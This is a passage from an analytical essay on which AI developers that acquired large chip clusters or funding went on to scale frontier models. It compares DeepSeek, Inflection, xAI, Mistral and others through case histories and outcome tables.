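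DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, by the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is less than half of what its 2021 cluster could have done in 90 days, although DeepSeek trained V3 on newer chips. When R1 followed in January 2025, outsiders still disagreed widely about the company's resources. DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, while Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis guessed that it could use more than 50,000 newer Nvidia chips.

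In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time, about 50 billion yuan. According to sources cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), Liang supplied about 20 billion of it himself, which helped him keep control, and told investors that the company was interested only in making its models more intelligent. A second round followed in October. Caijing's *梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), summarising The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reports that nearly 30 investors put in 105.5 billion yuan and that state investors' share rose from 2% in the first round to 27%. DeepSeek had doubled its target partway through, partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and partly to protect itself if the AI boom ended. Together the two rounds raised about 155 times what High-Flyer had spent on its second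 cluster.

DeepSeek still can't get all the chips it wants, even when it has the money. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) argue that DeepSeek can't buy enough compute for its models and that Huawei lacks a frontier laboratory to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's chips and software by 2028, possibly 2027. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model already serves substantial traffic on Huawei's Ascend 950. The published code also runs on Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek hasn't committed to a single supplier.

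Training on Huawei's chips is less advanced. James (2026) reports in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* that, according to the Shenzhen government, a team led by Huawei ran the later stages of training for the model in June on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Together, those chips are only about as fast as 760 H100s. Feng (2026) adds in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips work well for running finished models but poorly for training. DeepSeek's growing use of Huawei chips leaves more of the scarce Nvidia chips for training, so it is not a sign that DeepSeek has settled for serving users.

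### Inflection, which stopped

Inflection's early steps were stronger than High-Flyer's, and their purpose was clear. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman started the company in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a leading DeepMind researcher, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. In June 2023, having already launched a chatbot called Pi, it raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s. That November it announced Inflection-2, a model trained on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ operations, roughly half of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4.

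On 19 March 2024 Microsoft's chief executive told staff that Suleyman had joined to run its Copilot assistant and other consumer AI products (Sina, *DeepMind联合创始人加盟微软*, 2026). Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff also joined Microsoft. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to Inflection's models, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

Inflection trained a large model, as an observer could have predicted in 2023, but it did not go on to train the much larger ones it intended to. It had chips, money, a product and a finished model near the frontier, but it still had to raise billions more for each later generation while its chatbot earned very little.

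### xAI, whose intent was plain

Elon Musk incorporated X.AI in March 2023. About two weeks later, he signed an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April, reporters learned that he had bought about 10,000 chips for Twitter, which he owned.

The chips alone were as ambiguous as High-Flyer's, since Twitter could have used them to rank posts and choose advertisements, and the letter suggested that Musk did not intend to scale. The doubt lasted only days, because Musk said on television that month that he would build a rival to ChatGPT. In July he introduced a team of 11 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories. His purchase, statement and hires were now all consistent with an intent to scale, and each required a different level of commitment. The letter committed him to nothing, and it would also have suited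 someone who wanted his competitors to slow down.

xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to take more than 10²⁶ operations. It came less than two years after the company's founding. By 2026 the business had become part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and had so many chips that it rented them to competitors. According to International Business Times UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026), Google and Anthropic had committed $26 billion, and Reflection AI agreed to pay $150 million a month. SpaceX went on training models of its own.

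### Counting the outcomes

In the table below, "scaled" means that a developer trained a general-purpose model that competed with the leading ones at release, and then continued training. "Stopped" means that it gave this up. The outcomes for Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are as of the end of 2025 and could change with a later release or closure.

| Developer | First step that met the rule | How observers saw it then | What followed | Outcome |
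|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-Flyer (DeepSeek) | About 10,000 A100s, 2021 | A rich man's hobby | V3 and R1, then 155 billion yuan of new money in 2026 | Scaled |
| xAI | About 10,000 chips, 2023 | A late start by a man who wanted a pause | Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the largest known AI data centre | Scaled |
| Mistral | More than €1 billion raised by mid-2024 | Europe's answer to OpenAI | Another €1.7 billion, and a large model trained on 3,000 chips in 2025 | Scaled, narrowly |
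| Inflection | $1.3 billion and 22,000 chips, 2023 | A well-funded rival to OpenAI | Leaders left for Microsoft in 2024 | Stopped |
| Microsoft's own models | About 15,000 H100s for one model, 2025 | Insurance against relying on OpenAI | Its models share Copilot's work with OpenAI's and Anthropic's | Undecided |
| Safe Superintelligence | $1 billion raised, 2024 | Great ambition and no product | No model released | Undecided |
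| Thinking Machines | $2 billion raised, 2025 | A star team and no product | A service for fine-tuning open-weight models | Undecided |
| Reflection AI | $2 billion raised, 2025 | America's answer to DeepSeek | Its Beam model and a $6.3 billion chip contract, both in 2026 | Undecided |

Three of the eight scaled, one stopped and four are undecided. The share that scaled, 38%, is close to the 10 in 31 countries that turned nuclear latency into an arsenal, but eight cases are too few to draw strong conclusions. If they were a random draw from many similar developers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. Moving Mistral, which used far fewer chips in 2025 than the leaders, to the undecided group would leave only two that scaled.

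Compute alone would be a poor test of whether these developers scaled. Epoch AI once identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Inflection roughly met that threshold in 2023, but DeepSeek's V3, a far more influential model, did not. Of the eight developers, only xAI is among the five whose compute Epoch AI now estimates regularly.

The sample isn't random either. Several developers that meet the rule aren't among the twelve candidates, including Anthropic, which passed $1 billion in 2023, and the Chinese developer Moonshot. Adding those two would bring the total that scaled to five out of ten. The list also consists of well-known developers that journalists wrote about, so it would leave out a company that quietly cancelled a chip contract or a state that kept its cluster secret.

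A deeper flaw in the rule is that it depends on what the chips were for. Nobody could have confirmed in 2021 that High-Flyer's chips were for general-purpose models, and the fund is in the table because of what it did two years later. A rule based only on chip purchases would have to include every company that bought 10,000 chips for advertising, driverless cars or cloud rental. Most of those companies never trained a frontier model, so the share that scaled would be much lower than 38%. An observer who sees only a chip order needs this lower figure.

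### Which steps told the groups apart

Four early steps were public for most of the eight developers by the end of 2025:

| Step | Of 3 that scaled | Of 1 that stopped | Of 4 undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted for 10,000 or more chips, as far as the public knew | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Raised about $1 billion from outside investors | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Had leaders or researchers from a top laboratory | 2 | 1 | 4 |
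| Released a large language model of its own | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Inflection took all four steps and still stopped, while High-Flyer took only two before 2026 and continued. The table has only one stopped case, which is too few to estimate a likelihood ratio, but it shows that none of these steps guaranteed that a developer would continue. Famous founders seem to be particularly weak evidence, because the founders of Adept and Character.AI included inventors of the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and both companies also stopped.

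Liang offered Yu a different test. He said that people who really believe in AI buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts with cloud companies, while speculators rent for short periods. This test correctly classes High-Flyer, xAI and Mistral as believers. It also classes Inflection as one, which is probably right. The test identifies a developer's intent but doesn't predict whether that intent will last.

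Increasing commitments don't distinguish the groups either. High-Flyer went from 1,100 chips to 10,000, and Mistral's funding rounds mostly grew, but Inflection also raised about $225 million in 2022 before its much larger round in 2023.

Who controls the money may matter more. Liang paid for DeepSeek from his own fund, and Musk could draw on his wealth and reputation, so neither had to persuade a sceptical board every year. Microsoft, one of Inflection's main investors, had its own AI plans and ended up hiring Inflection's staff. Mistral is an exception, since it depended on outside investors and kept going. Still, an observer can often find out who funds a developer and what that funder wants, and few indicator lists include this.

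### Losing the will and losing the means

A developer may stop because it no longer wants a frontier model or because it can no longer build one. The two cases look alike from outside but lead to different forecasts, because a developer that lacks only the means may start again if someone supplies them.

Inflection's leaders still seem to want to scale. In August 2025 Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, a model that Suleyman's group had trained on about 15,000 H100s, and in November he announced a team to work on superintelligence. Adept's founders also went on to frontier work at Amazon, and Character.AI's did so at Google. In all three cases the start-up stopped scaling, but its leaders took their ambition to a company with more chips. Anyone tracking developers' intent to scale should have followed these people to their new employers.

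Aleph Alpha is a better example of a changed aim. Its founder said in 2024 that having a European language model was no longer enough of a business to justify the investment. But his statement reflects a lack of money as much as a new aim, because a company with unlimited money would not have needed to choose.

Microsoft had the means to pursue AGI alone, but its agreement with OpenAI limited its freedom to do so until a revision in October 2025. Its superintelligence team followed within weeks, so its earlier restraint had been poor evidence that it wasn't interested. Its use of other companies' models doesn't show a lack of interest now either. In the summer of 2025 the executive Charles Lamanna persuaded Microsoft to pay for Anthropic's models in Copilot, and by October 2026 Copilot was dividing tasks among OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Microsoft's own models, according to Parekh (2026), in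 *AI*. Buying in a model gave Airbnb a reason not to train one, but a company of Microsoft's size can do both.

DeepSeek kept trying to scale when an export ban limited its access to chips and its parent fund shrank. It designed models that needed less compute, adapted its software to second-choice chips and finally sold a stake in itself. A developer that had lost interest in scaling would have had no reason to do this. It would be more likely to let chip contracts lapse, replace its own model with a supplier's, and stop replacing researchers who leave. When Character.AI's founders left, the company announced that it would make more use of other developers' models.

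Reflection AI is the hardest undecided case to predict. Its $6.3 billion contract with SpaceX covers 42 months of chips at $150 million a month, and is worth more than three times what the company raised in October 2025. Few organisations would sign such a contract unless they intended to train a very large model, although the evidence is weaker if Reflection can cancel cheaply. Its ability to pay depends on investors or customers it may not have yet. In June 2023, Inflection had also just raised more than $1 billion, arranged for many chips and hired people from DeepMind, but nine months later its leaders were working for Microsoft.
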